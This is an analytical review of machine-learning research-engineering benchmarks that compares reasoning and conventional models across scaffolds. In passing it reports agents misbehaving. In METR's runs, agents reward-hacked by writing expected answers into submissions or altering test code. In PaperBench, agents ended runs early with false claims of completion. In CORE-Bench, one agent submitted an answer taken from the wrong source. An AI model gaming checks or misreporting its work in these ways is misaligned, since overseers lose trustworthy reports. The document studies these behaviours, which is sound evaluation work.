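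R1 scored 21.7 points higher with AutoMLGen than with AIDE, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview. But AutoMLGen ran on different hardware, an A800 graphics processor, and Du, Yan and colleagues used the May 2025 update of R1. In Chan and colleagues' tests, changing only the hardware made little difference to GPT-4o, whose medal rate was 9.1% with no graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. They found no sign that it had tried to use the second. An agent that trains larger models would probably benefit more from better hardware.

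Du, Yan and colleagues tested which parts of AutoMLGen mattered by starting from an ordinary tree search on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite and adding the parts one at a time. The medal rate rose from 40.9% to 50.0% with the notes, to 59.1% when the model could also see earlier attempts in its branch, and to 68.1% with borrowing between branches. Each addition won medals in two more competitions in a single run, so the order of importance is uncertain. The total gain of six competitions is harder to attribute to chance, and it came without any change to the model.

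### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has continued to use MLE-bench to test whether its models could help improve themselves. For the o1 system card, it used all 75 competitions and allowed 24 hours per attempt, extended to 100 hours in some experiments. It reported the share of competitions in which a model won at least a bronze medal after one attempt or after several. The o1 models led GPT-4o by at least 6 percentage points with both one attempt and ten.

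More surprisingly, o1-preview did better than its successor, o1, when given ten attempts. OpenAI found that o1-preview won a medal in 37% of competitions, 10 percentage points more than o1 before safety mitigations and 13 more than o1 after them. With fewer attempts, the models were close. These results don't establish that further reasoning training made o1 worse at Kaggle. The blogger thezvi argues in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the system card's tests were not run on the o1 that OpenAI released.

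Results in later cards are hard to compare with the first results because the set of competitions changed. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex uses a subset of 30 competitions called MLE-bench-30. Each competition accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the medal rate on that subset, compared with 1.3 on the full benchmark and 4.5 on Lite. A different mix of easy and hard competitions would change the medal rate even if the model did not improve. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking also include MLE-bench in their sections on self-improvement.

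### Extra computation for small reasoning models

The most direct test of thinking would run one model in one scaffold with thinking on and then off. Osman (2025) ran a related test in *Scaling Inference Time Compute for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, keeping the reasoning model fixed and adding computation around it. The models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning smaller open models on 800,000 of R1's reasoning traces. They ran in AIDE on ten competitions from MLE-bench Lite, normally with six attempts at each. Each attempt had 25 steps, starting with five drafts.

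Osman tried three ways of spending more computation within a step:

- Reflection: the model criticises its new script and revises it before running it.
- Sampling: the model writes three scripts and keeps the first one that works.
- Planning: the model writes a plan without code, then writes the script one part at a time.

The 7-billion-parameter model won no medals in plain AIDE or with reflection or sampling. Most of its failures were basic coding errors, such as wrong file paths. The 14-billion model's medal rate rose from 5.0% in plain AIDE to 8.3% with reflection and 10.0% with sampling. The 32-billion model's rate was 11.7% in plain AIDE and fell to 5.0% with reflection. Osman attributes the fall to overthinking, in which the model changed code that was already correct. Sampling lowered the rate to 10.0%, although more of the model's submissions were valid, and planning raised it to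 15.0%.

These differences are small. In 60 attempts, 11.7% is seven medals, 5.0% is three and 15.0% is nine. Osman's main claim is that planning brought the 32-billion-parameter model level with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The claim is based on the number of competitions in which at least one of six attempts succeeded, which was three out of ten for both models. o4-mini still had the higher success rate per attempt, at 20.0%. The 25-step limit also favours methods that do more reasoning, since it does not count the time their extra model calls take.

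The thesis uses a conventional model as a baseline, identified as GPT-4o in some places and GPT-4-Turbo in others. The baseline's medal rate was 13.3%, slightly above the 11.7% of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in plain AIDE. Training a small model to imitate R1's reasoning evidently did not make it better at Kaggle than a strong conventional model. Osman did not test the small models without the distillation, so this result is little evidence of what reasoning training adds to a given base model.

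### Whether models remember the competitions

Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o did well because its training data covered the competitions and their winning solutions. For each competition, they measured the average probability that GPT-4o's base model assigned to each token in the competition page and the five most popular discussion posts. This measure of familiarity did not correlate with GPT-4o's score. They then rewrote every description to remove Kaggle's name, the competition's name and unnecessary detail, and ran GPT-4o in AIDE ten times. The medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% for the original descriptions.

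The test is reassuring about GPT-4o, but it has limitations. The rewritten description that Chan and colleagues print still includes distinctive column names, such as "scalar_coupling_constant", so a model that knew the competition could recognise it. They also did not repeat the test with o1-preview. If a reasoning model is better at recalling and adapting a winning approach, some of its advantage could come from memory, and this would not show up in the GPT-4o result.

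Chan and colleagues give no assurance about later models, which may have been trained on more Kaggle material and on discussions of the benchmark itself. A scaffold can also supply such knowledge. AutoMLGen's notes, for example, include techniques drawn from discussions of machine learning competitions.

Cheating seems less likely to explain o1-preview's lead. An automated check flagged 14.1% of its medal-winning submissions as possibly written by hand, without a trained model, compared with 0.6% of GPT-4o's, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm.

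### Current models under one harness

In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (October 2026) compared ten models on MLE-bench Lite, including one they trained themselves. Each attempt had 12 hours, one H200 GPU and up to 3,000 steps. Their harness leaves more decisions to the model than AIDE does. It stores earlier solutions in a tree, but the model chooses which one to continue, when to go back and what to submit. They also reported results in two general coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

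| Model | Runs | Medal rate, MLExpert harness | Medal rate, coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | 1 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) |
| MLExpert | 3 | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 1 | 63.6% | not reported |
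| Nex-N2.5-mini | 3 | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) |

The six larger models won between 14 and 17 medals, and each had a single run. Qwen's three runs had a standard error of 5.5 points, which implies that its single runs typically varied by about two competitions. If the larger models varied by a similar amount, their order could change in a repeat. Their order did change with a different harness, and GLM-5.3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tools. However, the coding-tool results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 come from another paper.

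The comparison cannot show what reasoning contributes, because it includes no model with thinking turned off. It lists an effort setting only for GPT-5.5.

The results for MLExpert itself are more informative about training. Du, Shi and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested it after each stage in the same harness, three times over. Imitating examples of general coding and tool use raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 47.0%. Imitating runs by stronger models on Kaggle and scientific tasks raised it to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning on Kaggle tasks raised it to 72.7%. In the last stage, the reward after each experiment was

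$$R = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if the model caused an execution error} \\ -0.6 & \text{if there was otherwise no scorable submission} \\ -0.4 + T & \text{for a valid submission without a medal} \\ 1.0 + T & \text{for bronze or silver} \\ 2.0 + T & \text{for gold} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is 0.2 if the score improved on the previous valid submission, −0.2 if it fell, and 0 if it was unchanged or there was no earlier one. The reward applies to everything the main model wrote since the last experiment, including its reasoning.

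This comparison is better controlled than o1-preview against GPT-4o, because the starting model is known and the harness did not change. However, it measures something different, because the training taught a model to run machine learning experiments, and about 70% of the gain came from imitation. The design of the reinforcement learning also mattered. When Du, Shi and colleagues applied Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, to whole runs, the score fell from the same 62.1% starting point to 56.1%. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the algorithm may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped. A method that works well on mathematics answers does not automatically work on a 12-hour run in which many decisions share one final reward.

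In one competition, on recognising birds from recordings, the gain from reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, came from improving the solution over the run. Before this stage, the model's first solution scored 0.60 and its final one 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After it, the scores were 0.58 and 0.964. Du, Shi and colleagues removed competitions that overlap with MLE-bench from the training tasks, so their training did not include this one, though they trained the model extensively on others with the same kind of medal thresholds.

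### Which scores can be compared

Only results with the same letter in the table below are comparable. Comparisons within A, C, D or E are mainly between models, and comparisons within B are between scaffolds.

| Group | Model | Scaffold | Competitions | Limit per attempt | Runs | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | o1-preview | AIDE | 75 | 24 hours | 16 | 16.9% |
| A | GPT-4o | AIDE | 75 | 24 hours | 36 | 8.7% |
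| A | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 75 | 24 hours | 3 | 7.6% |
| A | Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 75 | 24 hours | 3 | 3.0% |
| A | DeepSeek-R1 | AIDE | 75 | 24 hours | 1 | 14.7% |
| B | DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master | 75 | 12 hours | 3 | 29.3% |
| B | DeepSeek-R1 | AutoMLGen | 75 | 12 hours | 3 | 36.4% |
| C | o1-preview | OpenAI's o1 card | 75 | 24 hours | best of 10 by true grade | 37% |
| C | o1, after mitigations | OpenAI's o1 card | 75 | 24 hours | best of 10 by true grade | 24% |
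| D | R1-distilled, 32 billion | AIDE | 10 from Lite | 25 steps | 6 | 11.7% |
| D | o4-mini | AIDE | 10 from Lite | 25 steps | 6 | 20.0% |
| E | Six larger 2026 models | MLExpert harness | 22 (Lite) | 12 hours | 1 each | 63.6–77.3% |
| E | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MLExpert harness | 22 (Lite) | 12 hours | 3 | 37.9% |

When comparing scores across groups, it is easy to mistake a gain from the scaffold for a gain from the model. On the 22 Lite competitions, o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts in 2024, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 77.3% in 2026. Better models surely explain some of that increase, but R1 had already reached 62.1% on the same competitions in AutoMLGen in 2025, close to the 63.6% of its much newer relative, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, in the MLExpert harness.

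The highest scores come from systems that combine models. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a public tracker of MLE-bench results, listed the agent Disarray as the leader in March 2026, with a medal rate of 77.8% on the full benchmark and 90.9% on the low-complexity competitions. Disarray combines two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models with one model each from OpenAI and Google, so its score cannot be attributed to any one model's reasoning. It misses a medal in the equivalent of only two of the 22 low-complexity competitions, which leaves little room to measure further progress on that set.

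## Replicating papers: why early reasoning models did not simply win

On Kaggle competitions in 2024, o1-preview won medals about twice as often as any conventional model in the same scaffold. But a conventional model did best in the main test of PaperBench, published in April 2025, in which agents have to replicate a machine learning paper from its text alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a replication score of 21.0%, while the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.2% and 6.0%. o1 scored lower partly because it often ended its runs early. In a scaffold that prevented this, its score rose to 24.4%, while Claude's fell to 16.1%.

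### Six models, two scaffolds

Starace and colleagues ran six models on all 20 papers, three times each, with a 12-hour limit and one A10 graphics processor. Their main scaffold, BasicAgent, gives the model a shell, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader, and lets it end the run at any point. They also tested three of the models in a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, where the model cannot end the run.

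| Model | Type | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | conventional | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1, high effort | reasoning | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 6.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | conventional | 4.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | conventional | 3.2% | not tested |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 2.6% | 8.5% |

All the standard errors are below one point, so chance variation between runs can't explain Claude's 7.8-point lead over o1 in BasicAgent. Claude also had the higher average on 15 of the 20 papers.

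OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored three times as high as GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that often had trouble using the tools, scored lower than GPT-4o.

R1's small lead over GPT-4o depends on a single paper, about a method for statistical inference from simulations. R1 averaged 36.4% on it, with three runs ranging from 21% to 55%, while GPT-4o averaged 1.6%. Without that paper, R1 would average 4.4% and GPT-4o 4.2%. Starace and colleagues gave three of R1's 60 runs a zero for using forbidden sources, which is too few to account for its low overall score.

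### Why runs ended early

In preliminary experiments, some models described a plan for replicating the paper but never wrote any code, and others didn't read the whole paper. Reasoning models such as o1 were especially likely to attempt the entire task in one response, putting several pieces of code into a single message to the tool that submitted the work. Starace and colleagues therefore renamed that tool "end task" and told the model to work in small steps until the time limit.

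Despite these changes, every model except Claude still frequently finished early in the main experiment, claiming either that the replication was complete or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. Most often the models justified stopping by claiming that the task called for only a partial reproduction. The instructions may have encouraged this reading by telling the agent not to worry about parts it failed to reproduce, because partial work would earn credit. But they also told it to use all the available time.

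Reasoning training may have contributed to the models' habit of trying to finish a task in a single response. R1-Zero, for example, trained on self-contained questions that it answered once, after thinking for as long as it needed. That training gives a model little practice at tasks that take hundreds of actions. But GPT-4o also stopped early, so reasoning training can't be the only cause, and Starace and colleagues did not test what caused the habit.

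IterativeAgent removes the "end task" tool and prompts the model at every call to take only the next step. If the model replies without using a tool, the scaffold sends a message telling it to continue. o1's average rose on all 20 papers, and o3-mini's overall score more than tripled. Claude's average fell on 14 papers. Claude had not been stopping early, so removing the tool could do little to help it, and the new prompts more likely caused its decline. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude would beat o1's 24.4% if BasicAgent kept its own prompts and only prevented early stopping, but they did not test this.

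Switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent raised o1's score by 11.2 points, more than its 9.1-point lead over GPT-4o in BasicAgent. GPT-4o might also have gained from IterativeAgent, so the experiment doesn't show how much of o1's lead would remain if neither model could stop early.

### Code written, code run and results matched

The table gives average scores, in percent, separately for code that looks correct (Code Development), code that ran (Execution) and output that matches the paper (Result Match). The human figures come from the best of three attempts at each of three papers.

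| Agent | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
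| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Claude led in BasicAgent because it wrote much more of the required code. o1 wrote a little over half as much but scored 5.7% on execution, against Claude's 1.8%. With standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7 points, that difference is probably real, so o1 may have been better at getting its code to work. The other two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, both scored 1.0% or less on execution, so the evidence applies to o1 rather than to reasoning models in general.

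Preventing o1 from stopping more than doubled its score for code and left execution about where it was. Nearly all of its 24.4% therefore came from code that the judge had read, not from experiments that had run. To see how much, let $x$ be the share of the rubric's weight that falls on code, and assume that every paper has the same mix of weights. Even if all the remaining weight fell on execution,

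$$43.3x + 4.5(1-x) = 24.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.51$$

and code would contribute about 22 of the 24.4 points. If some of the weight fell on matching results, where o1 scored zero, the contribution of code would be larger still.

The running times are further evidence of this. Starace and colleagues allowed each submission's script 12 hours on the fresh machine, but the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. Few of the experiments in these papers could finish in that time at full scale, so most scripts probably crashed, covered a small part of the paper or ran a reduced version of it. The human attempts also lost most of their points between writing code and running it, although they did far better than any model at both.

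The judge's accuracy limits what the code scores can show. The judge, o3-mini at high effort, had an overall F1 score of 0.83 against human graders. It scored 0.94 on matched results and 0.82 on execution, but only 0.72 on code requirements, which produced most of the points and on which random guessing would score 0.45. Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of requirements, so they don't explain o1's rise from 19.5% to 43.3%. But a consistent preference for one model's coding style could affect a gap as small as the one between o1's best score, 24.4%, and Claude's, 21.0%.

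### Thirty-six hours of o1 against human researchers

Starace and colleagues also ran o1 in IterativeAgent for 36 hours and graded snapshots of its repository along the way. o1 reached 26.0%, only 1.6 points more than in 12 hours. Its progress had mostly levelled off after the first hour.

For comparison, eight people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning tried to replicate four papers, with three people working independently on each. They worked part-time over four weeks, and their recorded hours included time when experiments ran unattended. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and o1 was ahead for the first several hours. The humans overtook it after about 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, they scored 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1.

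The comparison somewhat favors the humans. After the first week, only the best of the three human attempts at each paper continued, whereas o1's curve is an average of three runs. The participants could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but neither advantage explains why o1 stopped improving.

The longer run didn't increase o1's score for code. Its execution score rose from 4.5% to 7.4%, which is within the margin of error, and its score for matching the paper's results rose from zero to 1.4%. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve its submission afterwards. The scaffold may have made this harder, because it deleted old messages when the model's context filled up. Late in a run, o1 may no longer have been able to see why it had written a piece of code or which fixes it had already tried.

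The 24.4% score was also expensive to obtain. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the full benchmark, and the judge cost another $66 per paper.

### PaperBench scores since then

Later work confirmed that these models could do better than they had in the first scaffolds. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tested o3-mini and R1 on five papers from PaperBench Code-Dev, the variant that grades only code. In IterativeAgent, with an hour per run, o3-mini scored 24.6% and R1 27.0%. In PaperCoder, a scaffold with a fixed workflow for turning a paper into a repository, they scored 42.3% and 52.2%. Access to a library of techniques and tested code from related papers raised those scores to 53.2% and 60.3%.

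The scores are the best of three runs on a small set of papers, so they can't be compared with R1's 6.0% on the full benchmark. Within the study, though, changing the scaffold affected scores much more than changing the model did. R1 could evidently write much of a paper's code when the scaffold broke the work into stages.

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete set of 2026 scores and introduces a scaffold called AiScientist. A coordinating agent calls specialists that read the paper, rank the tasks, write the code and run the experiments. Each specialist records its plans, decisions and failures in shared files, which specialists read in later calls. Chen and colleagues ran two models in AiScientist and in both of the original scaffolds, with 24 hours and one H20 GPU per paper.

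| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | AiScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.3% ($6 per paper) | 20.6% ($27) | 30.5% ($16) |
| GLM-5 | 22.6% ($5) | 22.4% ($55) | 33.7% ($12) |

IterativeAgent nearly doubled o1's score, but it changed the scores of these newer models by about a point or less and cost 4 to 11 times as much as BasicAgent. The most likely reason for the small change is that newer models no longer stop early, so a scaffold that forces them to continue only adds steps.

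AiScientist scored about 10 points higher than both older scaffolds, and much of the gain came from its shared files. When Chen and colleagues removed them, GLM-5's score fell by 6.4 points. This fits the suggestion that o1 levelled off partly because it lost track of its earlier work, although GLM-5 is a different model in a different scaffold. They also tested GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort in OpenAI's Codex, where it scored 29.5% at $33 per paper. GLM-5 in AiScientist scored higher on 14 of the 20 papers. None of these results has an error estimate because grading the benchmark once cost about $832, so the four-point difference between the two systems is uncertain.

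A change of judge probably explains why the BasicAgent column shows no progress a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% in 2025. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which may apply the same rubric more strictly than o3-mini did, but confirming this would require grading the same submissions with both. The comparison could also overstate progress, because the papers date from 2024 and most of the original code is online. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were unlikely to have learned from that code, but warned that later ones might.

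As of April 2026, the best of these agents met about a third of the weighted requirements. This is below the human score of 41.4%, though that score covered only three papers and used the older judge. Chen and colleagues did not run any model both with and without reasoning, so their results are better evidence about scaffolds than about reasoning.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar problem outside machine learning. In each of the 93 tasks, the agent must reproduce one key experiment from a paper in a field such as photonics, chemistry or robotics, using the field's own simulation software. The evaluators again rerun each submission from scratch. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, but scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks.

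Since 2025, the weak point has shifted to validating the paper's claim. Averaged over ten agents, the scores were 62.7% for setting up the scientific model, 61.8% for executing it and 42.9% for validation. Execution improved partly because the task is narrower. The agents receive a working software environment and reproduce one experiment rather than a whole paper. Taking more turns was not associated with higher scores. Claude Fable 5 averaged 112 turns and scored 58.0%, only about a point below GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 349 turns. All ten agents ran at their highest reasoning setting, so these results can't isolate the effect of that setting either.

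### CORE-Bench: when the code is supplied

*CORE-Bench* tests the more limited skill of running a paper's existing code. When Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced it in 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks.

A year later, reasoning models did not stand out on this benchmark either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results on the 45 hardest tasks for models using CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. GPT-4.1, a conventional model, solved 33.3%, compared with 26.7% for GPT-5 at medium effort and 24.4% for o3. DeepSeek-V3 solved 17.8% for $25, and R1 solved 6.7% for $81. V3 and R1 share a base model, so this is the closest available comparison on replication, but they differ by only five tasks, and the V3 tested was a March 2025 update, two months newer than R1.

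CORE-Agent probably held some of the reasoning models back. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the benchmark's tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that the agent could read from existing files. They corrected the benchmark and ran several models in different scaffolds on the 39 tasks of the corrected version.

| Model and effort | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own tool |
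|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | not tested | not tested | 84.6% (Codex CLI) |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 51.3% | not tested | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |
| GPT-5.4, high | not tested | 84.6% | 97.4% (Codex CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 82.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | not tested | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 100% | 82.1% | not tested |
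| Claude Opus 4.6, adaptive reasoning | not tested | not tested | 92.3% (Claude Code) |

GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 20 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 37 with Codex CLI. Varying the effort setting within Codex CLI changed its score by only two tasks. GPT-5's 84.6% is also far above its 26.7% on the leaderboard, although that difference includes the effect of corrections to the benchmark.

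When the original code failed in CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 tended to look for an answer elsewhere. It read the answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. One task asked for a classifier's AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data were broken, so GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, it ran the program, traced a crash to the number of parallel data-loading processes, changed that setting and got the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired the same broken links in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold did not affect every model in the same way.

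Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with reasoning turned off. A strong model in a suitable scaffold evidently does not need a long chain of thought to run existing research code, though reasoning training may still help Opus 4.6 when reasoning is off. Nadgir and colleagues have no two runs of a Claude model that differ only in whether reasoning is on. Comparing the accuracy of two such runs would now reveal little, because four other agents missed just one task each.

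## Research engineering: the same base model before and after reasoning training

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them comes closer than most comparisons to isolating the effect of reasoning training. METR tested both in early 2025 on software and research tasks that take many actions, and found R1 only slightly better. R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 35 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for V3. R1 was also only marginally better on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems.

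### V3 and R1 on METR's general tasks

The 35-minute figure comes from METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, which covers 76 tasks in areas such as cyberattacks, AI research and general software engineering. The tasks take people between 5 minutes and 8 hours. METR fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. At an 80% chance of success, no model in the comparison had a horizon longer than 20 minutes.

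The small gap surprised METR because DeepSeek had reported much larger ones on other benchmarks. R1 led V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, two tests of self-contained programming problems. Its lead was only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs bugs in real software projects, and 3 points on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing. This pattern suggests R1's training helped most on problems like those it had trained on, which a model can solve in a single answer.

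METR's scaffold may also have narrowed the gap. At each step, the model writes a plan, three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It then rates each command twice, and the scaffold executes the one with the highest average rating. V3 therefore used extra computation to plan and compare options, even though it had no reasoning training. R1 could already do some of this in its chain of thought, so it had less to gain from the scaffold.

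### Half-hour runs on RE-Bench

METR used six of the seven RE-Bench problems. It left out a small scaling-law experiment because agents can do well on it through lucky numerical guesses, and repeated attempts give them more guesses. V3 and R1 both ran in AIDE. In R1's runs, V3 read the results and provided feedback, because R1 would have used too much of the limited time on this easy step.

Each run lasted 30 minutes. To estimate what a model could do in $T$ hours, METR took the best of $k$ runs:

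$$S(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(s_1, \dots, s_k)\right], \qquad k = 2T$$

A 16-hour score is thus the best of 32 half-hour runs, and it could differ from the model's score after 16 continuous hours. Taking only the best run also favours a model whose runs vary widely.

METR made only a few runs on each problem, at least seven with R1 and five with V3. If each was a single half-hour run, the 16-hour scores must come from reusing the same few results and cannot exceed the best of them.

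With 16 hours, R1 matched a human expert at the 28th percentile. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* puts V3 at the 24th percentile with 8 hours. The time budgets differ, so the four-point gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training. When R1 and V3 both had 16 hours, each performed about as well as o1 did with one hour. R1 was far behind o1 even though both are reasoning models.

METR's evaluations of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are each inconsistent about how the model ranks against GPT-4o. R1 is level with GPT-4o in the summary of its evaluation but below it in the results section. V3 is slightly above GPT-4o in one part of its evaluation and below it in another. All three models probably had similar scores.

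### Tool use, hosting and token budgets

R1 had no built-in support for calling tools, so it wrote commands as blocks of text. The scaffold executed the first block and discarded whatever followed. R1 sometimes wrote no command, wrote several, or invented the output of a command that had never run. V3 used the same format. It could repeat a failing action many times, and its arithmetic errors led it to misread the scores it received. METR suspected that further training on agent tasks would have improved R1 considerably, and suggested the same for V3.

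The scaffold also removed R1's chain of thought from the record before each new call. METR found that this and the change in command format raised R1's scores on a separate set of development tasks. But removing the chain of thought meant that R1 could not return to a line of reasoning from several steps earlier unless it had written the conclusion somewhere else.

METR ran R1 through another company, Fireworks, to keep its tasks out of DeepSeek's training data, but Fireworks's speed varied. RE-Bench runs are timed, but METR doubts that slow responses explain R1's low score, because R1 split its time between thinking and running commands much as other models did. On the general tasks, METR excluded about 3% of R1's runs because unstable servers made them exceed the time limit.

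R1 could use up to 8 million tokens per run on the general tasks, four times V3's limit. It often used them to second-guess its earlier reasoning or repeat work, and it could not shorten its reasoning even when told it was close to the limit. METR thought a higher limit might help R1. The experiment is a fair test of R1 as DeepSeek released it in January 2025, but these problems make it a poor guide to how much reasoning training can help a model that has also learned to use tools.

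### A larger test in June 2025

METR repeated the comparison in June 2025 with updated versions of both DeepSeek models. It used eight runs on each of 131 tasks, of which at most seven came from RE-Bench, and published the results alongside earlier ones for other companies' models. The table gives time horizons in minutes, with METR's uncertainty intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Type | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
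|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | conventional | 9 (4–18) | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | conventional | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | conventional | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | conventional | 29 (13–58) | 4.6 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 22 (11–40) | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | reasoning | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 |
| o1 | reasoning | 39 (18–82) | 6.0 |
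| o3 | reasoning | 92 (46–169) | 20.4 |

R1's horizon was 46% longer than V3's, a larger difference than in the first test, though the intervals overlap heavily. The March update to V3, still a conventional model, closed more than half of that gap. At an 80% success rate, the updated V3 had a longer horizon than either version of R1. Reasoning training may therefore have made R1 better at occasionally solving a longer task without making it more reliable.

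The token limits were again 8 million for R1 and 2 million for V3. A preliminary analysis suggested that higher limits would not have helped either model much. R1 had a longer horizon than V3, but it also took about eight times as much working time.

o1-preview's horizon was 2.4 times GPT-4o's, and o3's was 2.4 times o1's. Both ratios are well above the 1.5 for R1 and V3, but they include changes to the scaffold and possibly to the base model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without reasoning training, had a longer horizon than o1-preview. Since RE-Bench supplied so few of the tasks, all of these horizons mainly measure general software work.

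METR also looked for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task as intended. A monitoring model, o4-mini, checked the transcripts, and staff reviewed the runs it rated most suspicious. Out of 1,048 runs per model, they confirmed 10 attempts by V3, 2 by R1 and 15 by R1's May update. The agents usually wrote the expected answers directly into their submissions or altered the testing code. METR set the scores of runs it identified as cheating to zero. The highest count is 1.4% of runs, so cheating had little effect on the DeepSeek comparison. METR's earlier, brief review of RE-Bench runs had found no reward hacking by R1 or V3.

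### The joint US and UK test of o1

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes separately tested a version of o1 before its release in December 2024 and published their results together (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute used MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve a machine learning model's quality or speed. A score of 0% is the starting solution, and 100% is the best human result, or the highest possible score if there was no human result. Each model made ten attempts at each task.

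| Model | Type | Average attempt | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | reasoning | 48.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | conventional | 48.6% | 72.5% |
| o1, pre-release | reasoning | 47.7% | 81.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | conventional | 30.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | conventional | 23.6% | 55.9% |

o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4o, much as it had on MLE-bench, and it was ahead on every task with a published score. But a conventional model, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did just as well. Anthropic had raised Sonnet's score by 18.6 points between June and October without turning it into a reasoning model, which is about three quarters of the 25.1-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview. Other improvements in training can evidently produce gains of similar size.

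These averages are based on very few tasks. The American institute describes nine, but its results table omits one, on predicting house prices, and the published averages match the other eight. The standard errors of the average scores range from 4 to 7 points, so the ranking of the top three models is unreliable.

o1 did stand out on one task, which was to make a language model generate text faster. It averaged 41.0%, against 14.2% for o1-preview, 8.7% for the newer Sonnet and 3.0% for GPT-4o. The uncertainty on o1's figure is about 15 points, which suggests that some of its ten attempts achieved large speedups and others very little.

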